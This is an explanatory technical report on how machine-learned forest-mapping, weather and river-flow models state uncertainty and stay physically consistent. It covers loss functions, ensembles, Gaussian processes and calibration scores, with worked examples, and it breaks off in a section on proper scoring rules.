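# Uncertainty and physical consistency in machine-learned Earth-observation and geoscience models

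## What these models predict and what they learn from

Earth observation (EO) means measuring the Earth's surface and atmosphere with satellite or airborne sensors. Neural networks now turn those measurements into maps of forests, crops and floods, and related networks forecast weather and river flow. Developers train each network on a large set of inputs paired with known answers, which practitioners call "ground truth" or simply "truth". A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs are close to those answers. The developers do not write down how a forest reflects radar or how a storm grows.

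Developers mostly judge these models by accuracy, which is how close the outputs are to answers kept out of training. Anyone who acts on the outputs also needs calibration and physical consistency, which researchers test less often. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a model gives a 90% range for the height of each tree stand, about nine in ten stands should fall inside their range. Physical consistency is how well the outputs agree with physical laws and the known physical relations among variables, so a forecast should not, for example, create water out of nothing. Gou, Salberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Uncertainties of Satellite-based Essential Climate Variables from Deep Learning* and found that many studies still gave no uncertainty.

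A forest map, a ten-day weather forecast and a river-flow prediction show how these models work and how much their predictions depend on the target values used to train them.

### A forest map

Carbon accounting requires estimates of the mass of wood across whole regions, but field crews can only reach small plots. Mapmakers therefore estimate canopy height from satellite images and convert it into carbon. Estimating a physical quantity from satellite measurements is called retrieval. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) describes a model of this kind for Brazil. The network predicts canopy height for every 10 m pixel from ten visible and infrared bands of Sentinel-2 satellite images, radar echoes at two wavelengths and an elevation map. A fitted formula, 0.89 × h^1.645, then converts the height h in metres into carbon in tonnes per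 hectare, which gives about 123 tonnes per hectare for a 20 m canopy. Because the exponent is above one, a height that is 10% too low makes the carbon estimate about 16% too low.

The reference heights came from aircraft that fired laser pulses at the forest. Part of each pulse bounces off the treetops and part off the ground, and the difference between the two returns gives the height. The reference carbon values came from 124 field plots of 30 by 30 m, where crews measured every woody plant with a trunk at least 5 cm thick. They calculated biomass from these measurements with a general equation that links tree size to mass, rather than weighing any trees, so the "measured" biomass is itself the output of a model. In the laser data, a height of zero can mean either bare ground or missing data, and the mapmakers had to delete heights above 80 m as noise.

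Most of the world has no airborne laser survey, so tree heights there usually come from GEDI, a laser instrument on the International Space Station. It samples spots about 25 m wide, and their recorded positions are typically off by about 10 m. At the edge of a forest, this error can assign a tree's height to a pasture. GEDI also overestimates heights on steep slopes and can record trees on bare rock. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke, 2026) also reports cropland that GEDI had labelled as more than 30 m tall. The paper's training procedure shifts each track of laser spots by up to one pixel to find its best fit, which corrects some of the position error but does not correct the false heights.

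The Atlantic Forest network was trained from scratch. Many other mapmakers start from a geospatial foundation model, a network pretrained on large amounts of satellite data and then adapted to many mapping tasks. Its main part, the encoder, turns an image into a long list of numbers that describe the image's contents. Pretraining needs no labels because the network can learn from tasks such as filling in hidden parts of images. A mapmaker can then freeze the encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged, and train only a small task head that converts the list into tree height or crop type. One encoder can serve many heads, and each head needs relatively few labels, but a head can use only the information that the encoder keeps from the image.

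The global canopy-height map from Meta and the World Resources Institute uses an encoder of this sort, pretrained without labels, and a decoder trained on heights measured by airborne laser. Freezing also works on more specialised networks. Schrödter and colleagues froze all but the final layers of a network that already predicted tree height, then added a second small head to estimate the uncertainty.

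### A ten-day weather forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned model called AIFS alongside its physics-based one. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.1. The model takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the snapshot six hours after the second. The input snapshots contain temperature, wind, humidity and pressure-surface height at 13 levels, plus conditions at the ground, on a grid of about a quarter of a degree. For longer forecasts, the model uses its output as its next input, a procedure called rollout. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

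No one has measured the atmosphere at every point of such a grid, so the models use a reanalysis as truth. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) describes the result as "maps without gaps". Most learned weather models train on ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis, which gives hourly fields from 1940 onwards at a resolution of 31 km. AIFS learned its six-hour step from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022.

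ERA5 has known faults. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues) mentions a single-layer snow model and jumps in the soil data where production runs started without a continuous soil history. When Storm Egon reached the French coast in January 2017, the highest observed gust was 40.6 m/s, compared with 32.7 m/s in ERA5 and 38.7 m/s in its successor, ERA6. A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would reproduce its shortfall, along with its water and energy budgets, which do not quite close (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026, *PhysMetrics.Weather*). ECMWF expects to publish the first years of ERA6 only towards the end of 2027.

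The starting point of each forecast is also an estimate. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre produces this estimate by combining new observations with a recent short forecast. It also reports on an experimental model that skips this step and forecasts directly from the observations.

Rollout feeds a model's slightly wrong outputs back in as inputs, but a model that has only ever started from reanalysis has not been trained on such inputs. ECMWF therefore adds a second stage of training in which AIFS forecasts from its own forecasts, at first for one step and eventually for twelve, or 72 hours. A ten-day forecast is still 28 steps longer than the longest rollout in training.

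### River flow from rainfall

In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) trained a river model on 269 catchments in western Canada without dams or other flow regulation. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence day by day and carries internal numbers forward, so January snow can still affect the flow it predicts for May. It takes in a year of daily rainfall and temperature, plus fixed traits of the catchment, and predicts the day's flow. Models of this type are often trained on highly condensed information about the land. In *Joint distribution of upstream runoff governs downstream river-discharge prediction uncertainty* (2026), the training inputs are averages over the whole upstream basin, and the only ground truth is the flow at its outlet.

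The streamflow data treated as truth come from stream gauges, most of which record water level, not flow. A rating curve, fitted to occasional direct measurements of flow, converts level to flow. In the largest floods, the water rises above any level at which someone has measured the flow, so hydrologists have to extrapolate the curve, which makes the data least reliable for the floods that people most want to predict.

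### When the data change

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, for example because they come from a new region, sensor, season or climate.

*Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* reports larger height errors at new sites than on its test patches. The average error was 2.26 m on test patches in São Paulo state, 99% of which share an edge with a training patch. At three separate sites it was 2.82, 3.48 and 5.47 m. The largest error was at Rio Claro, an old eucalyptus forest where half the pixels are above 30 m, compared with only 1.4% of the test pixels. The global map from Meta and the World Resources Institute had an average error of 13.23 m at Rio Claro and underestimated heights by 42% overall. Its images were several years older than the laser survey, so tree growth may explain a little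 of its error.

Sensors differ in the wavelengths they measure and in their noise, so the same forest can give different readings after a satellite is replaced. Inland forests in São Paulo lose leaves in the dry months while the coastal ones stay green, so the mapmakers used year-long composites of the images to even out the seasonal differences.

Climate shift is already visible in the Canadian rivers. Gallant and Wilson compared flows from 2013–2022 with a 1980–2005 baseline. Flows above the baseline's 99.9th percentile occurred 2.3 times as often as expected, and on 603 catchment-days the river ran higher than at any time in the baseline. ECMWF partly addresses this problem for weather forecasting. According to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), the second stage of training uses only recent years, in part to match the present climate.

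### Why squared error produces averages

Training needs a formula that scores each output. A common choice is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between output and truth, averaged over all points. AIFS version 1.1 and the LSTM in *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) both use it. Training on this error has a side effect that explains many of the problems described later in this report.

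Suppose a storm of strength s is equally likely to hit place A or place B, and it is impossible to predict which from today's weather. The model has to give one forecast. Its squared error, summed over the two places, is as follows.

| Forecast | Storm hits A | Storm hits B | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm at A | 0 | 2s² | s² |
| No storm anywhere | s² | s² | s² |
| Half-strength storm at both | s²/2 | s²/2 | s²/2 |

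Predicting a weak storm at both places scores best by a wide margin, even though it is the only outcome that cannot happen. It is also physically wrong, because the kinetic energy of wind grows with the square of its speed, so two half-strength storms together carry only half the energy of the real one.

Meteorologists call the problem in the first row the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't, so it scores no better than a forecast of no storm.

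For any set of possible outcomes, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their probability-weighted average. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* (2026) sets out this result and adds that, when the equations of motion are nonlinear, the average of several valid solutions is generally not itself a solution. In the paper's toy test, a system jumps at random among the values −1, 0 and 1. From two of the three starting values, a network trained on squared error predicted about 0.75 and 0.50, values the system can never take.

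In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a forecast can reduce its squared error by understating variability. If the true field has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the truth, the expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ, which is smallest when σ = ρ. When the correlation has dropped to 0.6, the forecast with the lowest expected error has only 60% of the true standard deviation.

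Misplacement causes the most error for small features, because a given displacement is large compared with their size. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics of these models, gives the error of a misplaced wave as A²(1 − cos ℓΔθ), where A is the wave's amplitude, ℓ is the number of waves around the globe and Δθ is the displacement as an angle. Misplacing a thunderstorm system with a wavelength of 200 km by 50 km produces an error of about A², twice the error from leaving the system out. For a planetary wave 8,000 km long, the same displacement produces an error of less than a thousandth of A².

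This blurring appears in real forecasts. GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, predicted winter storm Eunice of February 2022 as too weak and too smooth three and a half days ahead. Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with a modified loss that does not reward weakening fine detail. The finest scale at which its forecasts kept realistic detail fell from 1,250 km to 160 km, which is good evidence that the loss, rather than the network, caused the blur.

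The river and forest models also underestimate high values. On the tenth of days with the highest observed flow, the Canadian model's predictions were too low by 1.3 mm of water per day, averaged over the catchment. On the tenth of days with the highest *predicted* flow, they were too low by only 0.25 mm. A forecast of the average outcome is likewise about right on days when it predicts high flow, but too low on days when flow turns out to be extreme. The Atlantic Forest network was trained on absolute error, which favours the median instead of the mean, but its predictions are also pulled towards the middle. In the test patches, it underestimates canopy above 40 m by about 16 m and overestimates canopy below 10 m by about 1 m. Satellite signals hardly change once a forest is tall and dense, so many heights fit the same image.

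### Two questions that accuracy leaves open

A low average error leaves a user with two questions about any single output: how sure is the model, and could this output occur?

The Canadian river model is accurate by the usual standard, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow. Gallant and Wilson measured its uncertainty by the disagreement among ten copies of the network trained from different random starts. For flows higher than any in the training record, the actual errors were spread about 18 times as widely as that disagreement implied. Unreliable rating curves may explain part of this, but anyone who relied on the model's uncertainty estimate to plan for a flood would have allowed far too small a margin of error.

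Before its 2025 update, AIFS produced skilful forecasts that were not always physically consistent. They often contained negative rainfall, and in some places they showed more convective rain, the kind that falls from rising warm air, than total rain. Setting the negative values to zero afterwards, a common remedy, hides the negative rainfall but doesn't correct the excess convective rain.

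## Sources of uncertainty and how a model can state them

The predictions from the ten copies of the Canadian river model differed far less from one another than from observations of the river. Disagreement between copies reflects only some of the reasons a prediction can be wrong, and every other method of estimating uncertainty also accounts for only some of them. The forest map illustrates these reasons.

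### Where the errors in a forest map come from

Haze, sun angle and detector noise change the brightness that a satellite records, so two images of an unchanged stand never match exactly.

The reference labels also contain errors. Yadav, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks*, trained networks on biomass labels from Finland that derive partly from laser-measured canopy height and so inherit its errors. Some label errors are random and others are systematic. GEDI's overestimates on steep slopes are systematic, so a network trained on them learns to overestimate there too, and more GEDI data would not correct this.

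Even a perfect label may be matched to the wrong piece of ground. A GEDI spot covers about as much land as five 10 m pixels. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, pair each spot with a 3 by 3 block of pixels, which is about the right size but may be in the wrong place because of GEDI's position errors.

Other errors come from the model and its training set. Very tall stands are rare, so the network has few examples to learn from. The form of the model may be wrong. For example, the formula that converts height into carbon in the Atlantic Forest map gives the same carbon estimate for a dense hardwood and a light-wooded species of equal height. The forest may also be unlike any in the training set, as the old eucalyptus at Rio Claro was.

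Few studies account for every source of uncertainty. Young and Keshav name error in the reference measurements as one component of total uncertainty, but they leave it out and treat GEDI's biomass estimates as the truth. Their ranges therefore describe where a GEDI estimate would fall, which may differ somewhat from the actual biomass.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually sort sources of uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter among outcomes when the inputs are identical, such as the range of tree heights that produce the same satellite signal. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, for instance because there were too few training plots. The usual shorthand is that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

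In their survey of satellite-based climate variables, Gou and colleagues call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from problems with the data, in training or in use, and epistemic if it comes from imperfections of the model. They follow both kinds through the processing chain, from raw sensor readings (level 0) to finished maps (level 4), and the same error can change category along the way. An imperfect calibration formula is a model error for the engineers who apply it, but a data error for the mapmaker who receives the calibrated image. Learned models mostly enter the chain at level 2 or later, so their input data already contain both kinds of uncertainty from earlier stages.

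More data can reduce aleatoric uncertainty when it adds new inputs rather than more training examples of the same kind. If a cloud hides a pixel in the mapmaker's only optical image, thousands more training examples of cloudy pixels would not narrow the range of possible heights, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But radar passes through cloud, and next week's image may be clear, so adding either as an input can remove much of the uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, gives the general rule that extra inputs lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model is harder to fit and needs more data.

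Error from using the wrong type of model is just as hard to classify. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that counts this error as aleatoric because no amount of data removes it while the type of model stays the same. Another school counts it as epistemic because a better type of model would remove it.

An unseen forest type is the hardest case. Suppose that every training plot lies in forest A, and that biomass in forest B depends on something the plots in A carry no information about, such as the density of B's wood. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analyses a simplified version in which the unknown is a single coin flip. Under the standard measure, all the uncertainty about B is epistemic, because anyone who knew the result of the flip would have none. Yet no number of extra plots in A would reduce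 it, while a single plot in B would remove it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere reduces. The split also matters when B is sampled only rarely. If one plot in 10,000 falls in B, a campaign of 1,000 plots will probably miss it.

Young accepts that most practitioners would say "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some kind of data, but points to software that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data.

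Gou and colleagues advise against dwelling on the distinction, since real data rarely allow a clean separation and decision-makers mostly need the total uncertainty. That is reasonable advice for someone buying carbon credits, but a forest agency with money for 200 more plots needs the distinction to decide whether to put them in the same forests or in new ones.

### Predicting a range directly

A network can output two numbers for each pixel, a mean height μ and a standard deviation σ. Developers train it with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which, apart from a constant, is

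½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the label. No one supplies a correct answer for σ, but the loss still favours an honest one. Suppose the predicted height is wrong by 4 m. A stated σ of 1 m gives a loss of 8.0 and a σ of 16 m gives 2.8, while a σ of 4 m gives the lowest possible value, 1.9. Over many similar pixels, σ settles near the typical size of the error. In practice the network predicts the logarithm of σ or σ², which keeps σ positive.

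A normal distribution fits height poorly in some places. In scrubland, a model could well predict a mean of 1 m with a σ of 2 m, which implies a 31% chance of negative height.

Quantile regression makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For example, a network can predict the height that 90% of the true values should fall below. For a label y and a predicted quantile q, the pinball loss is τ(y − q) when y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below, where τ is the target fraction, here 0.9. During training, each label above the prediction raises it with a gradient of size 0.9, and each label below lowers it with a gradient of size 0.1. These gradients cancel when nine labels in ten lie below the prediction.

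Schrödter and colleagues train a model to predict eleven quantiles at once, from 5% to 95%. Yadav and colleagues predict three, and add penalties that keep the quantiles in order and push the share of labels between the 10% and 90% quantiles towards 80%. Unlike a Gaussian range, which is always symmetric, their range for biomass was usually wider in its upper part than in its lower part. This suits a network that mostly errs by underestimating biomass in dense forest.

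A network trained with either loss learns its stated range from the scatter of labels around its predictions, so the range combines sensor noise, random label error and position mismatch. The range cannot reflect a consistent bias in the labels, because training compares the predictions only with those labels. On an unfamiliar forest, the range can be as wrong as the predicted height, since both are outputs of the network. Conformal prediction can rescale the ranges afterwards, using labels held back from training.

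### Comparing several networks

The ten copies of the Canadian river model were a deep ensemble, a set of networks that differ only in their random starting values. If each network predicts a mean and a variance, the total variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means:

σ²(total) = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ̄)²

The index m identifies each network, and μ̄ is the average of the networks' means. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. The invented example below shows five networks' predictions for one pixel of familiar forest and one of unfamiliar forest.

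| | Familiar forest | Unfamiliar forest |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1, mean and σ (m) | 18, 3 | 12, 3 |
| Network 2 | 20, 3 | 20, 3 |
| Network 3 | 21, 4 | 27, 4 |
| Network 4 | 19, 3 | 16, 3 |
| Network 5 | 22, 4 | 25, 4 |
| Average height (m) | 20 | 20 |
| Average of the variances (m²) | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Variance of the means (m²) | 2.0 | 30.8 |
| Total variance (m²) | 13.8 | 42.6 |
| Total standard deviation (m) | 3.7 | 6.5 |

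Each network alone gives the same uncertainty for both pixels, so only the disagreement between the networks shows that the predictions for the second forest are less reliable.

An ensemble's uncertainty estimates fail when all its networks make the same mistake. Gou and colleagues trained ten networks to estimate snow cover in Scandinavia, with clouds masked out of the training labels, and applied them to the Alps. The networks mistook some clouds for snow, but most of these errors came with high uncertainty. In cloudier images, however, the ensemble often predicted 100% snow in the middle of thick clouds, with almost no uncertainty.

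Young shows how such false agreement can arise. In the coin-flip problem, the best prediction for the unseen case is a hedge between the two possibilities, and good training brings every network to that hedge. The disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. In a second experiment, with linear models that had more parameters than data, the disagreement depended on how widely the developer scattered the starting values. These are toy problems, and real ensembles fall somewhere between the two, but the results are a good reason not to take agreement among models as evidence of low epistemic uncertainty.

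Dropout sampling can substitute for an ensemble and requires less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, the network gives a different prediction for the same image on each run, and the variance of these predictions replaces the variance of the ensemble members' means. Young and Keshav used 100 runs for one of their comparison models, with a fifth of the units off each time. They warn that the method may understate uncertainty far from the training data. The runs are all variants of one trained network, whereas each member of an ensemble is trained separately.

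### Measuring distance from the training data

A Gaussian process treats the heights at all locations as jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that grows with the similarity of their inputs. Its variance for a new pixel is

s² − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where s² is the variance before any data, k lists the covariances between the new pixel and the training plots, K holds the covariances among the plots, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. Take a single plot with no measurement noise and a starting standard deviation of 10 m. A pixel that has a correlation of 0.9 with the plot gets a standard deviation of 4.4 m. At a correlation of 0.1, it keeps 9.9 m. Unfamiliar inputs thus widen the range automatically.

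A Gaussian-process head applies this calculation to an encoder's output, so the encoder's faults affect the result. If the encoder gives thick cloud and snow nearly the same numbers, a head trained on snow but not cloud will treat cloud as if it resembled the training data.

The computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of plots, so doubling the plots multiplies it by eight. GEDI has too many laser spots for the exact method, although approximations exist. The variance formula also contains no labels, so once the developer has fixed the covariances, the variance depends on where the plots are and not on what the crews found there.

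Young and Keshav instead use a neural process, a network that takes nearby GEDI measurements and the outputs of a frozen foundation model and predicts a mean and a variance. Because it receives the measured values, it can learn to predict a larger variance where nearby readings conflict as well as where they are sparse.

### Noisy labels and whole-map samples

Networks that map land cover, floods and landslides predict classes. The network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025) put a Gaussian distribution on each score, whose mean and standard deviation the network predicts from the input. They draw 1,000 sets of scores, divide each score by a constant tuned for each task, apply softmax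 and average the resulting probabilities. They use the variance of the 1,000 probabilities as the measure of uncertainty. Where labels are often wrong, the network can learn a wide distribution, which limits how much any one bad label affects training.

The noise-aware network was tested on four datasets, each with a different cause of label noise. The table compares it with an ordinary network. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases found, and AUPRC summarises the trade-off between these two shares over all detection thresholds. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

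| Task and data | Why the labels are noisy | F1, ordinary → noise-aware | AUPRC, ordinary → noise-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover in ten European countries, optical images (BigEarthNet) | Countries used different labelling methods | 0.748 → 0.754 | 0.816 → 0.829 |
| Landslides in Hokkaido, Japan, radar | Outlines drawn in the field do not line up with the images | 0.545 → 0.593 | 0.660 → 0.640 |
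| Volcanic ground movement, radar interferometry (Hephaestus), ResNet-50 network | The atmosphere produces patterns that resemble movement | 0.436 → 0.518 | 0.437 → 0.518 |
| Wildfire danger in Greece, weather and land data | A dangerous day without a fire counts as safe | 0.767 → 0.776 | 0.872 → 0.883 |

The gains for land cover and wildfire are small. The volcano result depends heavily on the network. F1 rose from 0.339 to 0.495 with DenseNet121 but fell from 0.402 to 0.387 with the smaller ResNet-18. The test labels also come from the same noisy sources as the training labels, so these scores only partly measure how close the predictions are to the truth.

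Kondylatos and colleagues also checked the uncertainties by discarding the most uncertain test cases in batches and measuring the loss on the rest. The loss fell at all nine steps for land cover and wildfire, at seven for landslides and at four for volcanoes. Worryingly, though, the wildfire model's uncertainty was low in cases where a fire did break out, whether or not it had predicted the danger correctly.

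The study draws the noise separately for each class and independently for each pixel, but real errors in neighbouring pixels are often linked. If the edge of a flood is in doubt, a whole strip of pixels is wet or dry together, and independent draws would produce unrealistic speckle. A stochastic segmentation network instead predicts one joint Gaussian for the scores of all pixels, so each draw is a complete, plausible map. For a patch of 128 by 128 pixels and a single class, a full covariance matrix would have about 268 million entries. To avoid this, the network predicts a few shared patterns of variation plus separate noise for each pixel, which takes about 180,000 numbers with ten patterns. The training loss is lower when the drawn maps give the labelled map a higher probability.

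### What each method captures and costs

| Method | Captures | Misses | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean and variance | Random sensor, label and position errors | Label bias, limited data, shift | One network | One run |
| Quantile regression | The same, including lopsided errors | The same | One network, or a new head on an old one | One run |
| Deep ensemble | Random errors if each member predicts a variance; limited data; some shift | Label bias and any mistake the members share | One full training per member | One run per member |
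| Dropout sampling | Limited data, roughly | Shared mistakes; random errors unless the network also predicts a variance | One network | Often dozens of runs |
| Gaussian-process head | Limited data and shift that show up in the encoder's numbers; a fixed level of noise | Label bias and anything the encoder discards | Cubic in the number of labels, unless approximated | One encoder run plus a comparison with the training points |
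| Stochastic segmentation network | Random label errors that neighbouring pixels share | Label bias, limited data, shift | One network, with sampling in the last layer | One run plus cheap draws |

No method in the table detects a consistent bias in the labels. A wrong model form is nearly as hard to detect. It increases the scatter that the first two methods learn, but ensemble members that share the wrong form can all produce nearly the same wrong answer.

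### Physics-based retrieval and the practice of metrology

A physics-based retrieval uses a forward model to calculate what the satellite would measure for a given state of the ground or air. An algorithm then searches for the state whose calculated signal best matches the measurement. Near the solution, the standard deviation of the result is the noise in the signal divided by the slope, which is the change in signal per unit change in state. If a radar signal rises by 0.5 units per metre of canopy height and has a noise of 1 unit, the height is uncertain by 2 m. In tall, dense forest, where the signal may rise by only 0.05 units per metre, the same noise gives an uncertainty of 20 m. This loss of precision can be calculated without any training examples from tall forest. With several measurements and unknowns, the covariance of the result is (AᵀQ⁻¹A)⁻¹, where A is the matrix of slopes and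 Q is the covariance of the measurement errors.

Propagating errors through a forward model works only as well as the model itself. Metrologists, who study measurement, use a "+0" term for effects that a measurement equation leaves out, and Gou and colleagues note that analysts usually assume these effects are small. In a test on monthly changes in the water stored in 189 river basins, a linear least-squares fit with propagated errors had 61.7% of its test errors within one standard deviation, compared with 67.3% for a deep ensemble and the 68% expected for a Gaussian. The linear fit was not a physical forward model, so the test illustrates the effect of ignoring the "+0" term more than any weakness in physics.

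The main attraction of learned retrieval is speed. AlphaGalileo's *Fast AI for satellite learns to quantify uncertainty* (2026) describes a network that estimates carbon dioxide from readings by NASA's OCO-2 satellite in milliseconds, compared with minutes for the physics-based method. The network predicts a mean and a variance, and several copies saved during one training run form an ensemble with little extra computation. More than 99% of the reference values fell within the predicted bounds. Those values came from the physics-based retrieval that also supplied the training targets, so the result shows that the network imitates the older method well, possibly including its errors.

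Developers can also combine the two approaches. In the river-basin test, Gou and colleagues drew many versions of the inputs according to their known errors and ran each version through every member of an ensemble. This raised the stated uncertainty around Hudson Bay and in northern Siberia, where the runoff data were least certain. Networks that had learned variances from the training set largely failed to capture the uncertainty in these regions. The combined method requires many more runs per prediction and needs error estimates for the inputs, which not every data provider supplies.

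Metrology also covers how errors relate to one another. Yoshida, Spady and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Essential Climate Variables*, use satellite measurements of sea surface temperature to explain the difference between independent and correlated errors. Detector noise varies independently from reading to reading, so it shrinks when analysts average many readings. Leftover cloud or a calibration fault shifts many readings together, and averaging does not remove that shift. Many finished temperature products do not report how their errors are correlated. Most of the learned methods above, in their usual form, also omit this information. They give each pixel its own variance but do not indicate whether neighbouring pixels are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

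## How a stated uncertainty is tested

All of these methods produce an uncertainty estimate for every pixel, but the estimate may be wrong. A predicted height is simple to check because a laser survey can measure the true height of a stand, but no survey can measure the true uncertainty of a single prediction. Testers therefore have to compare many predictions with their outcomes.

### Calibration, coverage, sharpness and discrimination

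If a flood model is calibrated, about 30% of the pixels it gives a 30% chance of flooding do flood. For ranges, the equivalent check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them. Coverage below the stated level means the model is overconfident, and coverage above it means the ranges are wider than necessary.

Sharpness is how narrow the predicted ranges are, or how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. It depends only on the predictions, so testers can measure it without labels. Discrimination is how well the stated uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones.

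Suppose that 5% of a region floods, and a model gives every pixel a 5% chance of flooding. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a rescue team couldn't use it to decide where to go, because it gives every street the same risk. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) use this kind of predictor in *Beyond Accuracy* to show that calibration constrains confidence only on average. Conversely, a model with 99% confidence in each correct label and 98% in each wrong one would discriminate perfectly between them, but would be far too confident in its mistakes.

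A model can also reach the right coverage with ranges that don't show where its errors are larger. A canopy model could reach exactly 90% by giving a range of 0 to 100 m for nine pixels in ten and an impossible height for the tenth. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) describes a model that predicts the number of fungal species in soil. Its 90% ranges were slightly too narrow, covering 85.4% of the test samples, but they tended to be wider where the error was larger, with a correlation of 0.47.

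The result of a calibration test also depends on how testers group the cases. Among trees taller than 30 m, Schrödter and colleagues found that fewer than 70% were below the model's 95% quantile. When they grouped the same data by *predicted* height, every group was well calibrated. The Canadian river model also had a much larger shortfall on days of high observed flow than on days of high predicted flow. A fair test of calibration uses groups that a user can identify in advance, such as all pixels with a predicted height of 20 m, or all pixels in one biome.

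### Scores for probabilities

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the predictions into bins by stated probability, then compare the average probability in each bin with how often the event occurred:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |p̄_b − ō_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total number of cases, p̄_b is the average stated probability in the bin and ō_b is the observed frequency. The invented example below covers 200 pixels of a flood map.

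| Stated probability | Pixels | Flooded | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| **ECE** | | | | | **0.095** |

On a map with many classes, testers usually group predictions by the probability of the top class, then compare that probability with the share of correct labels in each group. This ignores the probabilities of the other classes, so Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, recommend checking each class separately when users will add up probabilities to estimate an area.

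The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

With several classes, the squared differences are summed over the classes. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ(outcome i)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL). In practice, they differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a model assigns zero probability to a flood that then occurs, the mistake adds at most 1/n to its Brier score, where n is the number of forecasts, but makes its NLL infinite.

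In the example, 73 of the 200 pixels flooded, or 36.5%. The table below compares the model with a constant prediction of 36.5%.

| | ECE | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood model | 0.095 | 0.193 | 0.584 |
| 36.5% everywhere | 0 | 0.232 | 0.656 |

ECE ranks the useless constant prediction above the model, while the other two scores rank the model higher. Splitting the Brier score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty shows why. Reliability is calculated from the squares of the gaps in the first table (here 0.012). Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the bins differ from the overall frequency (0.051), and uncertainty depends only on how common floods are (0.232). The constant prediction has perfect reliability but no resolution.

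*Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that every proper score can be split in a similar way, into calibration and what remains after correcting it. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) points out that the Brier score is an upper bound on its own calibration part, the reliability term, so a model with a Brier score of 0.03 cannot have a reliability term above 0.03.

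### Why binned ECE can be gamed

Suppose the true chance of flooding is q and a model gives p. The expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the model's prediction, so the expected score is lowest when p = q. A score is proper if predicting the true probability always gives the best expected score. NLL is also proper.

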